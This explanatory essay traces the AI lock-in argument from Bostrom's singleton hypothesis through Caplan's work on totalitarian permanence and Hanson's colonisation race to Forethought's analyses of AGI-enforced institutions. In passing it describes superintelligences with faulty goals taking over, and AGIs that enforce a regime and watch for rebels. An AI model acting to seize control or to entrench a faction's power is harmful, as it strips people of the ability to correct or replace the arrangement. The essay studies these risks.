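# How the AI lock-in argument developed, from the singleton hypothesis to analyses of AGI

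## What does the lock-in argument claim?

The lock-in argument holds that advanced artificial intelligence could let a set of values, an institution or a holder of power persist for millions of years, so what people do around the time such AI arrives would shape everything that follows. The argument belongs mainly to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and to the study of risks from AI. Parts of it predate the name. In the 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian state could last forever. The argument took its present form in the early 2020s, when several writers combined these ideas with specific claims about what AI would make possible.

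The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. One government dominates this world militarily and wants its constitution to hold indefinitely, so it builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build robots that do not, and refer disputed questions to the AGI. The government stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The AGIs in daily use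 will learn and change over the years, so the government periodically loads the unchanged original and has it check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

When a case comes up that the drafters of a written text never imagined, somebody has to interpret the text, but a stored mind can judge the new case itself. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends the idea to human founders through whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer.

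### The six premises

The case takes a good deal for granted. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. **Power.** Some actor, or some group acting together, holds enough power to set the terms for everyone else.
2. **Preservation.** A record of that actor's goals can last without loss.
3. **Fidelity.** The agents who act for the institution go on carrying out those goals and not others.
4. **Security.** Outsiders, rebels, new technology and natural disasters do not disrupt the arrangement.
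5. **Contingency.** Which goals win is still open, and depends on what happens beforehand.
6. **Motive.** Somebody will want lock-in and attempt it, or people will drift into it by smaller steps.

The premises of power, preservation, fidelity and security together imply that an arrangement would last if somebody set it up. The motive premise adds that somebody will set it up, or that it will come about anyway. The contingency premise adds that earlier events determine which arrangement it is. The conclusion that early action has very long-lasting effects through values and institutions follows only if all six premises hold.

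Lock-in requires power as well as stable goals, since a group without power might keep its goals intact for a million years and matter to nobody else. That power need not belong to a single ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reason mostly about a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power and aims to keep it. MacAskill also allows for treaties that AGIs enforce between countries, and for a single country that locks in its own order and keeps a stable share of world power.

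Preservation does not guarantee fidelity, since a constitution can survive word for word while the officials sworn to it do as they please. Digital storage deals with preservation, because computers can copy data and correct errors. Fidelity raises the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody has solved it, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that humanity currently knows less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people. An AGI that starts out aligned must also stay aligned as it learns about the world, and learning may cause value drift, an unintended change in values over time. Human values seem to consist of intertwined intuitions and habits of thought, not a separate list, and a mind built that way could change its values while learning about something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of fidelity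 than of preservation or security. One remedy they propose for drift is reloading the original AGI, as in MacAskill's case.

The lock-in argument requires only human-level AI, not superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans in practically every field. A dominant institution could align human-level systems slowly and wastefully because it could forbid any rivals.

History gives little reason to expect that a regime could stay secure permanently. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other states defeated it. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after a US fleet arrived in 1853. All three cases involve outsiders, and a world government would have none, except for any alien civilisations. New inventions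 would remain a threat until technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no major technology is left to invent. Since no regime has yet made itself permanently secure, the lock-in argument has to show that AGI changes the conditions under which earlier regimes fell.

The argument needs contingency as a separate premise because stability alone does not mean that early action can change the long-run outcome. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list rivals to their own view in which the end point is the same whoever comes out ahead in this century: humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years, Darwinian competition pushes all life in space toward maximal reproduction, or moral reflection leads every civilisation to the same goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. They do not claim to have ruled these out, and they allow that most people might arrive at fairly similar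 ideas of the good if they thought for long enough.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who wanted his changes to last but lacked the means to make them permanent. He suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, the sun disc, and gave his monuments names that promised they would stand for ever. After his death, the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments came down. Lock-in could also happen by drift, without anyone setting out to fix the far future. People in a world with AGI might see wars and upheavals come much faster than before, and might have to make society far more stable just to stay safe and keep their influence during their own lifetimes. Once society was that stable, they or their successors might need little further effort to keep it that way for the next thousand years.

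The argument needs all six premises, so a strong case for one or two does little to establish it. A reader who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only about 26 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because the premises are not really independent. The same advances in AI that would make agents faithful would also help an institution watch for rebels.

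The conclusion matters to a dispute about priorities. Many people who care about the far future suspect that later generations will eventually undo the effects of almost anything done today. They usually make an exception for preventing human extinction, and the case for that doesn't depend on any of the six premises. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* answers the objection by arguing that values and institutions might be locked in this century. If so, preventing extinction is not the only way to affect the distant future, and which way to prioritize becomes a serious question.

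### Feasible, likely, bad

People who disagree about lock-in often fail to address each other's claims, because whether it could happen, whether it will happen and whether it would be terrible are separate questions that require different evidence.

*AGI and Lock-in* is almost entirely about whether lock-in is feasible. It claims that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This holds only if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the power to defend itself. The paper discusses only briefly whether they would agree, and judges the difficulty of coordination a significantly larger obstacle than the cost. One can therefore accept its whole technical case and still expect that nobody will ever act on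 it. MacAskill makes a stronger claim. He thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last this long, and for that he needs premises about politics and human motives as well as technology.

Whether lock-in would be bad depends on what gets locked in. The worry about lock-in is connected to existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of that potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These futures include extinction and a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value.

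It would be bad to lock in a constitution that requires reverence for one religion forever and forbids any philosophical inquiry that might unsettle it. If the religion were mistaken about something important, nobody could find out. A guarantee of basic human rights looks much better, particularly if people can still change the institution that protects it through voting and moral argument. Yet the same stored copies and loyal enforcers could preserve either one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a society may need some permanent protections to stop anyone from locking in bad values later.

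The good kind is still hard to pick out, because those who would impose the religious constitution also believe they are protecting something precious. MacAskill points out that leaving one's values open to replacement can seem morally reckless to anyone who holds them. For example, a liberal fears a future fascist takeover, just as a fascist fears a future liberal democracy. Anyone can therefore argue for locking in good values, including people whose own values are dreadful.

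### Three definitions, and a ruler who never changes his mind

Writers also differ over what "lock-in" means. Suppose a cure for ageing keeps a world dictator alive indefinitely, and he could repeal any of his laws but never will because he likes them. Whether his world is locked in depends on the definition.

According to Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021), if there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change over time, those values are locked in. The dictator's values meet the condition of not changing, even though he was free to revise them. But he is a human, not an AGI, so whether the definition covers his case depends on whether a government that runs on AGI but answers to him counts as an AGI singleton. The definition also doesn't cover a world of several powers, each impossible to dislodge within its own borders, because that world has no singleton.

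Ord defines lock-in as happening when key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This definition is hard to apply to a dictator whose laws will stand for a million years. His subjects find the laws almost impossible to change, but he could change them by signing a decree, so his world is not locked in if we count his options. MacAskill objects to definitions of this sort for this reason. He thinks powerful people who could alter society but will not are among the central cases the word ought to cover. The problem is worse with artificial minds, because if engineers build an AGI to dislike the idea of amending the constitution, it is hard to say whether the AGI is unable to amend it or just unwilling.

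Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of prediction rather than ability. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and is significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial chance. In value lock-in, the feature is the values of those with power. The uncertainty is that of a hypothetical observer who has watched the histories of millions of similar civilisations, and who treats only things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random.

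On this definition, the dictator's world is locked in if such an observer would confidently expect him to keep his laws. If he tires of them and repeals them in half of all comparable histories, his world was not locked in, even if he never repeals them in ours. "Never will" has to mean that an informed observer could have foreseen the outcome, not just that things turned out that way.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" for its AI model, Claude. Reason (2026) published the complaint that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the text and "can rewrite it tomorrow". Under Ord's definition, this power to rewrite the text is enough to show that it is not locked in. The power is not decisive under the predictive definition, where the recent revision is better evidence that the text is not locked in.

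Under the predictive definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China became the dominant world power, its form of government might later change beyond recognition, but the range of likely futures could still depend on which country had become dominant. The definition is broad enough to include human extinction, and the words "notable" and "significantly" set no sharp boundary. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which he uses for contingent effects that last about as long as civilisation and predictably alter its expected value.

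Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge a further weakness, which is that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish rash decisions from considered ones. It covers a junta that permanently imposes its first idea of a good society. It also covers a society that has reflected on its values for so long that it is unlikely to change them, even though it would still listen to a new argument.

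## Why did Bostrom think a single world power might be permanent?

In his early work, Bostrom treated permanent bad government as one kind of disaster among many. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counted a disaster as existential if it caused human extinction or did drastic and permanent damage to humanity's potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted only a decade would be horrible but, in his terms, "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. He said the same of a worldwide dark age, provided it ended.

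Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people live on but never become posthuman, his term for having abilities and lifespans greatly extended by technology. In a "shriek", a posthuman society arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman society gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

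Most of the shrieks are bad world orders that become permanent. In one, whole-brain emulation arrives before human-level AI. An emulated mind, or "upload", improves its own intelligence, and each improvement makes the next easier, until it is far more intelligent than everyone else. It can then stop other people from uploading, and the future reflects one egoist's preferences. In another, programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence faulty goals, and it takes over and pursues them. Bostrom also imagines an intolerant world government, perhaps based on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. A small group could form one by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals, and the world might then reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers".

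That passage already contains much of the later lock-in argument, but it doesn't explain why the regime would last. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a government that "is formed, is stable, and decides" to realise very little of what it could, so he assumes its stability. He comes closer to giving a reason in one of the crunches, where a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement dominates the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to defeat any insurrection. He compares this to *Brave New World*. He thought crunches were much less probable than bangs, while shrieks had "substantial probability". His estimate of at least 25 per cent covers existential disasters of every kind.

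### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom was using the word "singleton" by September 1998, when he defined it in an online discussion as a power that faces no external competition (Bostrom, 1998). He added that it could still choose to have ferocious competition inside it. In November he was still looking for a really good definition (Bostrom, 1998). *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the one he settled on, in which the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

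A singleton could be a world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, but it could also be a superintelligent machine or an upload that achieves world domination. The machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. A singleton could also exist without a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the values and the cultures together as a single agency.

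A moral code could also coordinate the whole world without a ruler. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders do better by joining. The code could then spread to everyone, and would coordinate them if it prescribed enough of their behaviour.

A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Many singletons could exist in the same universe, though, if they were too far apart to ever affect one another.

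Bostrom treats permanence as a separate question from the first power, the ability to prevent any threat to the agency's supremacy. This makes sense only if that power covers just the threats that exist at a given time. A government could then be beyond challenge in one century and vulnerable in the next, after somebody invents a new weapon. If the power also covered all future threats, it would almost guarantee permanence, because the agency would fall only if it stepped down or neglected to use its power.

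Even a permanent singleton would not necessarily lock in values. A democratic world republic could last a million years while its voters' values changed every generation. The singleton concept therefore covers the lock-in argument's power premise and part of its security premise, but not preservation or fidelity.

### Will a singleton form?

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. He sets no date and does not require the singleton to last, so a world government that collapsed after fifty years would make the hypothesis true.

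Bostrom's first reason is historical. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states, and now there are multinational organisations and regional alliances. He extrapolates this trend to a single top-level agency. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi finds a similar pattern in biology, where single cells came first, then many-celled organisms, then ant colonies and wolf packs.

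The extrapolation is weak evidence. As Assadi also observes, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and history has always involved competing entities. The trend toward larger-scale organization and the persistence of competition both fit the past, but they support opposite predictions about whether a few powers will become one. The most recent items on Bostrom's list also differ from the earlier ones, because a nation state can use force against a town that defies it, while global institutions generally have to rely on milder pressure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it believes are trying to build a bomb. The number of independent states also rose in the twentieth century, as the colonial empires and later the Soviet Union broke up.

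A trend toward larger units also does not imply that the largest one would stay united. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years, then dissolve into competing states, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth has left to support life.

Bostrom's second reason is that people may come to want a singleton, because some problems, such as arms races and a wasteful rush to settle space, might be unsolvable without one. He expects support to grow if such problems become more prominent, especially after a catastrophe, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. However, neither body acquired anything like the powers of a singleton, because governments wanted more coordination but would not give up their independence. Bostrom allows that people may resist a singleton if its drawbacks and risks outweigh its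 benefits.

People can sometimes solve such problems without a government. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced this system themselves. Whether this counts against Bostrom is unclear, because a worldwide version might itself be a singleton of the moral-code type. His definition covers so many arrangements that a prediction of a singleton is more likely to be right but less informative.

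The third reason is that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things with atomic precision. It could then use its technology to stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom developed this idea for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Nobody knows how large such a lead would have to be. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, by Assadi's figures, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95. But several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time. Wealth also may not be decisive. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its ability to shell Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. But if only one nuclear power learned to block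 missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than the others.

AI is thus one of several routes to a singleton. Bostrom suggests that lie detection and better communications might also help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder it, particularly if the singleton depended on strong central control.

How much of the future singletons would govern depends heavily on whether they last. Suppose the chance that one forms is 1 per cent per century. If singletons never dissolve, the chance that one exists after 10,000 years is about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising toward certainty. If they also have a 1 per cent chance of dissolving each century, the chance that one exists at any later date never exceeds a half. Bostrom also had a reason to fear that the absence of a singleton might become permanent, if people settled so many stars that nobody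 could ever bring them back under one authority.

### The singleton as a remedy

The appendix to *Existential Risks* outlines a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), on how competition could destroy what people value even if nobody wanted it to. Bostrom presents the outline as a suggestive narrative, not a proof. It begins with uploads and AIs, which can copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves at will, so they evolve much faster than humans.

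Some of these beings, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, spend part of their resources on things they enjoy that bring no competitive advantage. Others spend everything on getting ahead. If somebody enforces property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they have but own an ever smaller share of the total. If nobody does, they may lose everything and die out. We might not value what the winners do, and they might not even be conscious.

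A society could tax everyone else to keep the hobbyists competitive, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concludes that a singleton may be the only way to avoid this competition.

Competition has overridden human preferences before, as in Assadi's example of the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if given the choice.

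Bostrom (2009) doubts that modern life has escaped this kind of pressure. People in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, but he argues that human reproductive instincts are not in evolutionary equilibrium and that biological evolution takes many generations to reshape them.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what competition would do to the settlement of space. Robin Hanson, an economist who later criticised the lock-in argument, pictures space as mostly empty with scattered "oases" such as stars. A colonising craft, or "seed", lands at an oasis, and a colony grows there until it launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first to arrive gets the place. At the frontier, where almost every oasis is still free, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

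G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources the colony has left at launch after building the launch facility. C is the resources needed for each seed, and A is the average number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey.

If G is greater than 1 at the frontier, the settlers there are multiplying. Some of them could then pull ahead of the rest by launching a little earlier or flying a little farther and accepting slower growth. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until G equals 1, when there is no growth left to trade for speed. So if a frontier colony can launch a thousand seeds, it will push so hard for speed that on average 999 of them fail.

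The settlers' original values matter less and less under this pressure. Settlers who stop to build lasting civilisations fall behind, and those at the front come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire in the "cosmic commons".

Bostrom says the model predicts this race in the absence of a singleton, but that is his interpretation of Hanson's conditions. Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, that colonies can act independently, and that their values vary or can change. A singleton is one way to alter those conditions, but Hanson does not argue for one. His main purpose was to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. The wildfire he describes consumes the resources that support fast growth but leaves vast amounts of resources that support slower growth untouched.

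The model does support Bostrom's worry about timing. In an online discussion, Hanson (1998) explained that the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Restraint would therefore have to be in place before the race began. Bostrom likewise thought that a race might be difficult or impossible to stop once it had started, and that near-term choices could therefore commit humanity to a bad outcome in the very distant future. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era".

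The race is not inevitable even without a singleton. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's model relies on short hops between oases, which give selection many generations to work. If settlers could cross very long distances in one flight, selection would have less effect because there would be few generations. Settlers who want happy worlds also have a reason to race, since they can claim the stars first and build those worlds later. Racing would then eliminate their values only if those values changed along the way.

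Assadi adds that defence might become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore competitive pressure and live as they liked. That would protect the hobbyists even without an agency above them.

### What a bad singleton would lose

Bostrom warns that the remedy could itself become a disaster, because a bad singleton would face none of the checks that limit the damage when a single state goes bad. Other states may overtake a bad state economically, invade it or intervene in its affairs. Its people can emigrate, and foreign technology and science can filter in. More successful societies also give its reformers and revolutionaries an example to follow. Caplan later used this danger to argue against world government.

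A good singleton might reduce this hazard by preserving a variety of societies within its borders. But this safeguard depends on the singleton's goodwill, since a bad one could close the borders between regions or abolish the regions.

Bostrom lists these losses as disadvantages of a singleton, but they are also his best evidence that one might last. Rivals and the example of other countries have helped bring down bad regimes, and a singleton would face neither. He argues explicitly for permanence in only two sentences at the end of the note, where he writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable". He has in mind technologies for watching people and controlling their thoughts, which could let it stop any opposition at home before it started.

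Bostrom does not explain how these technologies would work or who would operate them. Surveillance helps a ruler find rebels among the population, but the people who run the system could use it against the ruler. If the chief of security seized power, the singleton might survive with entirely different goals. A ruler's peaceful death would pose a similar problem, since the note does not show that a successor would want the same things.

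The note mentions AI as something that could help a singleton form, but never as a way to keep the singleton's goals fixed. It contains nothing like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal to store an AGI and reload it to check later generations. In 2005, Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form and could conceivably be permanent. He argued for the first claim but did little more than suggest the second.

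Bostrom also had mixed views on surveillance. In 2002 he included it among the technologies worth promoting because it could help enforce rules against dangerous weapons, but he knew that dictators could exploit it and thought it important for people to be able to watch the agencies that watched them. Such two-way surveillance would make a bad singleton harder to sustain, though a singleton with full control of its domain could presumably stop the public from watching it.

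### Threats that nobody can prevent

The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) objects that no agency could have the first of Bostrom's two powers. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eliminate any agency no matter what it did. The leading candidate is the end of the universe, perhaps through heat death, a state of maximum disorder in which nothing can process information. Other candidates are the exhaustion of an essential resource and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. If even one such threat is real, no agency can prevent every threat to itself.

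The objection is right about the literal wording of the definition. Bostrom had conceded in 2002 that nobody can completely eliminate existential risk, giving vacuum decay as an example. But limiting the power to threats that some agency could in principle prevent is a small change that answers the objection.

The objection only slightly weakens the claim about permanence. The lock-in argument concerns millions or even trillions of years, and heat death is far more distant than that. Vacuum decay could happen at any time, but it would destroy the singleton's subjects and rivals too, leaving nobody to choose a different future.

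Threats that would remove a singleton but leave other people alive, such as rebels and aliens, are a greater danger to it. Technically Exists excludes these threats by definition, because an agency that causes a threat could have chosen not to. Distance makes rebellion especially hard to prevent. Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce property rights against craft travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and a singleton's police would face the same difficulty. If one shipload of dissidents escaped and founded an independent colony within reach, the singleton would no longer meet Bostrom's definition. To prevent this, it would have to control every launch or send out only crews it could trust to stay loyal permanently.

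## Could a totalitarian government last indefinitely?

Bostrom suggested that a bad world government might be permanent, but he did not explain what would keep it bad after its founders died. Caplan looks for an answer in twentieth-century history in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), extracts of which he had posted on the blog Econlib in 2005. He asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If they were short-lived by nature, he thinks totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk. But if future rulers could learn from history how to stay in power indefinitely, it would be one of the most important risks to prevent.

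Caplan uses "totalitarian" for brutal regimes that also wanted to remake human nature and turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. He borrows a list of their typical features from the historian Richard Pipes: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Authoritarian governments, which have more modest aims, have often lasted a long time. In Caplan's account, China went from totalitarian to authoritarian while remaining a dictatorship. So for totalitarianism to last, the ruling party has to stay committed to its ideology as well as stay in power.

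### How the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes ended

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Caplan argues that nothing inside the country would have removed Hitler, who faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator. Pressure at home did not push him into war either, since his generals favoured a less aggressive policy. Caplan somewhat overstates Hitler's safety, since a carpenter's bomb missed him by minutes in Munich in 1939 and army officers nearly killed him in 1944.

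Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes softened under their successors. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinist writers publish. The colleagues who later removed him stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes" but did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev became leader at 54. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed. China changed faster. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had in effect privatised agriculture and was moving towards a market economy.

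Caplan argues that communist rule was most secure when it performed worst, so its failures do not explain why reform came. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people, by the estimate he uses, and Mao stayed in power. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks the old guard could have prevented this. The Politburo could have considered only hard-liners as leader in 1985, and Mao could have killed everyone he suspected of wanting reform, including Deng.

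Caplan argues that the new leaders had lost faith largely because they could compare their countries with richer and freer ones. News of the difference got past the censors, and senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves.

This is a plausible reading of very few cases. Caplan concedes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it amounts to one observation. Successors' fear for their own safety could also explain the history he describes. Stalin had killed many senior party members, and Mao had purged Deng. People who have lived through that have a strong reason to end the terror, whether or not they know how well people live abroad. If that fear was the main motive, successors would want to moderate a totalitarian regime even in a world with no free countries.

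### The choice between isolation and contact

A regime that wants loyal successors can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. The next generation of leaders then grows up with fewer foreign ideas. But totalitarian economies are bad at innovation, and an isolated one cannot copy innovations from abroad, so it falls behind. Caplan expects neighbouring countries eventually to become strong enough to remove the regime at little risk. If the regime stays open in order to keep up, its future leaders see how other people live and lose faith in the system.

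A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no free society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might make the government more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply correctly than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

A few totalitarian states could also divide the world between them, as in Orwell's *1984*. Officials who travelled would find the same poverty everywhere, and each state would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies. Secession would be the main danger, because any new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad. Orwell thought permanent war helped to maintain ideological fervour. If he was right, that fervour would be harder to maintain under a single world government with no enemies.

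Caplan may exaggerate how badly isolation ends. North Korea is poor, but its nuclear weapons protect it, and the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice. Caplan himself notes that Stalin got nuclear weapons quickly by making them the Soviet economy's overriding priority. A backward regime can therefore sometimes build the weapons that protect it from more advanced neighbours. That makes a permanent totalitarian country easier to imagine than his dilemma implies, though such a country would not control the future of anyone outside its borders.

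*The Dictator Dilemma* (2023), a mathematical model of how information reaches an autocrat, supports the opposite answer to Caplan's. It implies that a dictator who wanted to govern well for a long time would have to let informed advisers run things, let them retract statements without punishment, and listen to a wide range of opinion. The paper concludes that all realistic autocracies are unstable and eventually degrade their societies. Caplan accepts much of the mechanism. He agrees that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and cites Stalin's refusal to believe that Hitler was about to invade. But bad government does not always remove a ruler from power, as the Chinese famine showed. Without rivals to exploit the damage, misrule would have to bring the government down by itself. That might still happen if frightened officials concealed an approaching disaster until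 nobody could stop it.

### Finding successors who believe

Caplan gives surveillance a much smaller role than Bostrom does. Cameras would help the police find dissidents, but totalitarian regimes could already control the population as long as their leaders remained committed. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet public afraid. The threat to the system came from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts until they reached the top.

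He suggests several ways a future regime might deal with secret sceptics. Brain scans could reveal a candidate's hidden doubts. Psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them noticeably less productive. Since political orientation is partly heritable, the party could use genetic tests to exclude people inclined to critical thinking. A more ambitious regime could take over reproduction entirely and breed loyal citizens in test tubes. He thinks the odds of a sceptic rising to power would eventually become extremely small.

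None of these methods is obviously reliable enough. A scan could find only the doubts a candidate already had, and a loyal official might develop new ones after seeing the state's real accounts. A genetic tendency to conform does not guarantee that an official will enforce a particular ideology decades later. Caplan acknowledges that earlier technology, such as fax machines and photocopiers, helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise, and that the effect of future technology is hard to predict. He still expects that it will eventually provide what a stable totalitarian regime would need.

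### Would Stalin still be in power?

Life extension would deal with succession differently, by making it rare or unnecessary. Caplan found it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be ruling if medicine had kept them in peak condition. According to the podcast interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Caplan put the chance at 80 per cent for Stalin. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in the interview.

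Sandberg had taken databases of political leaders and estimated how age affects their chance of losing power. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying how long something lasts. In its simplest form, with age as the only factor, the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b × age)

Here h(t) is the risk of losing power for a leader who has held it for t years. The term h₀(t) is the part of that risk that depends only on time in office, and b measures how strongly age raises the risk. After estimating b from the data, one can hold age constant and calculate how long leaders would rule if they did not age. Sandberg found that authoritarian leaders, who rule for about 12 years on average, would rule for only about four years longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also report this result.

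Stopping ageing would extend a dictator's rule only a little, because few dictators die of natural causes. A new dictator has many enemies and may fall quickly. His risk of losing power drops as he gets rid of competitors, then rises slowly, partly because he is ageing. Most dictators lose power to the ambitious people around them, and a dictator who didn't age would still face that threat.

Caplan's figure for Stalin, an 80 per cent chance of surviving in office from 1953 to 2018, implies a risk of losing power of roughly 1 in 300 each year, compared with about 1 in 16 for a leader who can expect to rule for 16 years. The average leader is a poor guide to Stalin, who had already outlasted most dictators by a wide margin when he died. Yet even if he never aged, an annual risk of 1 in 300 would give him only about a 3 per cent chance of ruling for a thousand years.

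Sandberg's average also doesn't show how the extra years are distributed. Every dictator might gain four years, or one in fifty might gain two hundred while the rest gain none. In a comment on Howard (2024), *Forever Leaders*, Yoav Ravid says that dictators differ from democratic leaders less in their average time in power than in how much that time varies. The exceptional cases matter most for lock-in, because a single world ruler who could not be removed would be enough to cause it.

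The average covers all authoritarian leaders, including members of military juntas, whereas Caplan was writing about totalitarian rulers with a party and an ideology behind them. There have been too few of those for a separate estimate. The length of a reign also differs from the life of a regime. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) estimates a median of about 69 years before a full autocracy becomes a democracy, long enough for several rulers. If one true believer overthrows another, the reign ends but the ideology survives. An unageing ruler might also stay in office for centuries but stop believing in the ideology.

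The four-year estimate is uncertain. Sandberg described his work as "a little statistical model" and gave no margin of error. The leaders in his data all expected to die eventually, and their rivals expected it too. A deputy who would have waited for a leader to die might attempt a coup if the leader could live indefinitely, which would make the true gain smaller than four years.

Jacob Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Medical progress is one of three explanations he examines. The trend does not contradict Sandberg, since dictators could be taking power later in life.

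### World government as danger and as remedy

Caplan thought political unification would be gradual and voluntary. The European Union had already taken Western and Central Europe perhaps halfway to a regional government, and other regions might copy it and eventually merge. Shared problems could also lead countries to unify. A global environmental agency with enough power to do its job would run much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect most of the economy. He acknowledged a recent trend towards secession, which made world government improbable in the near future.

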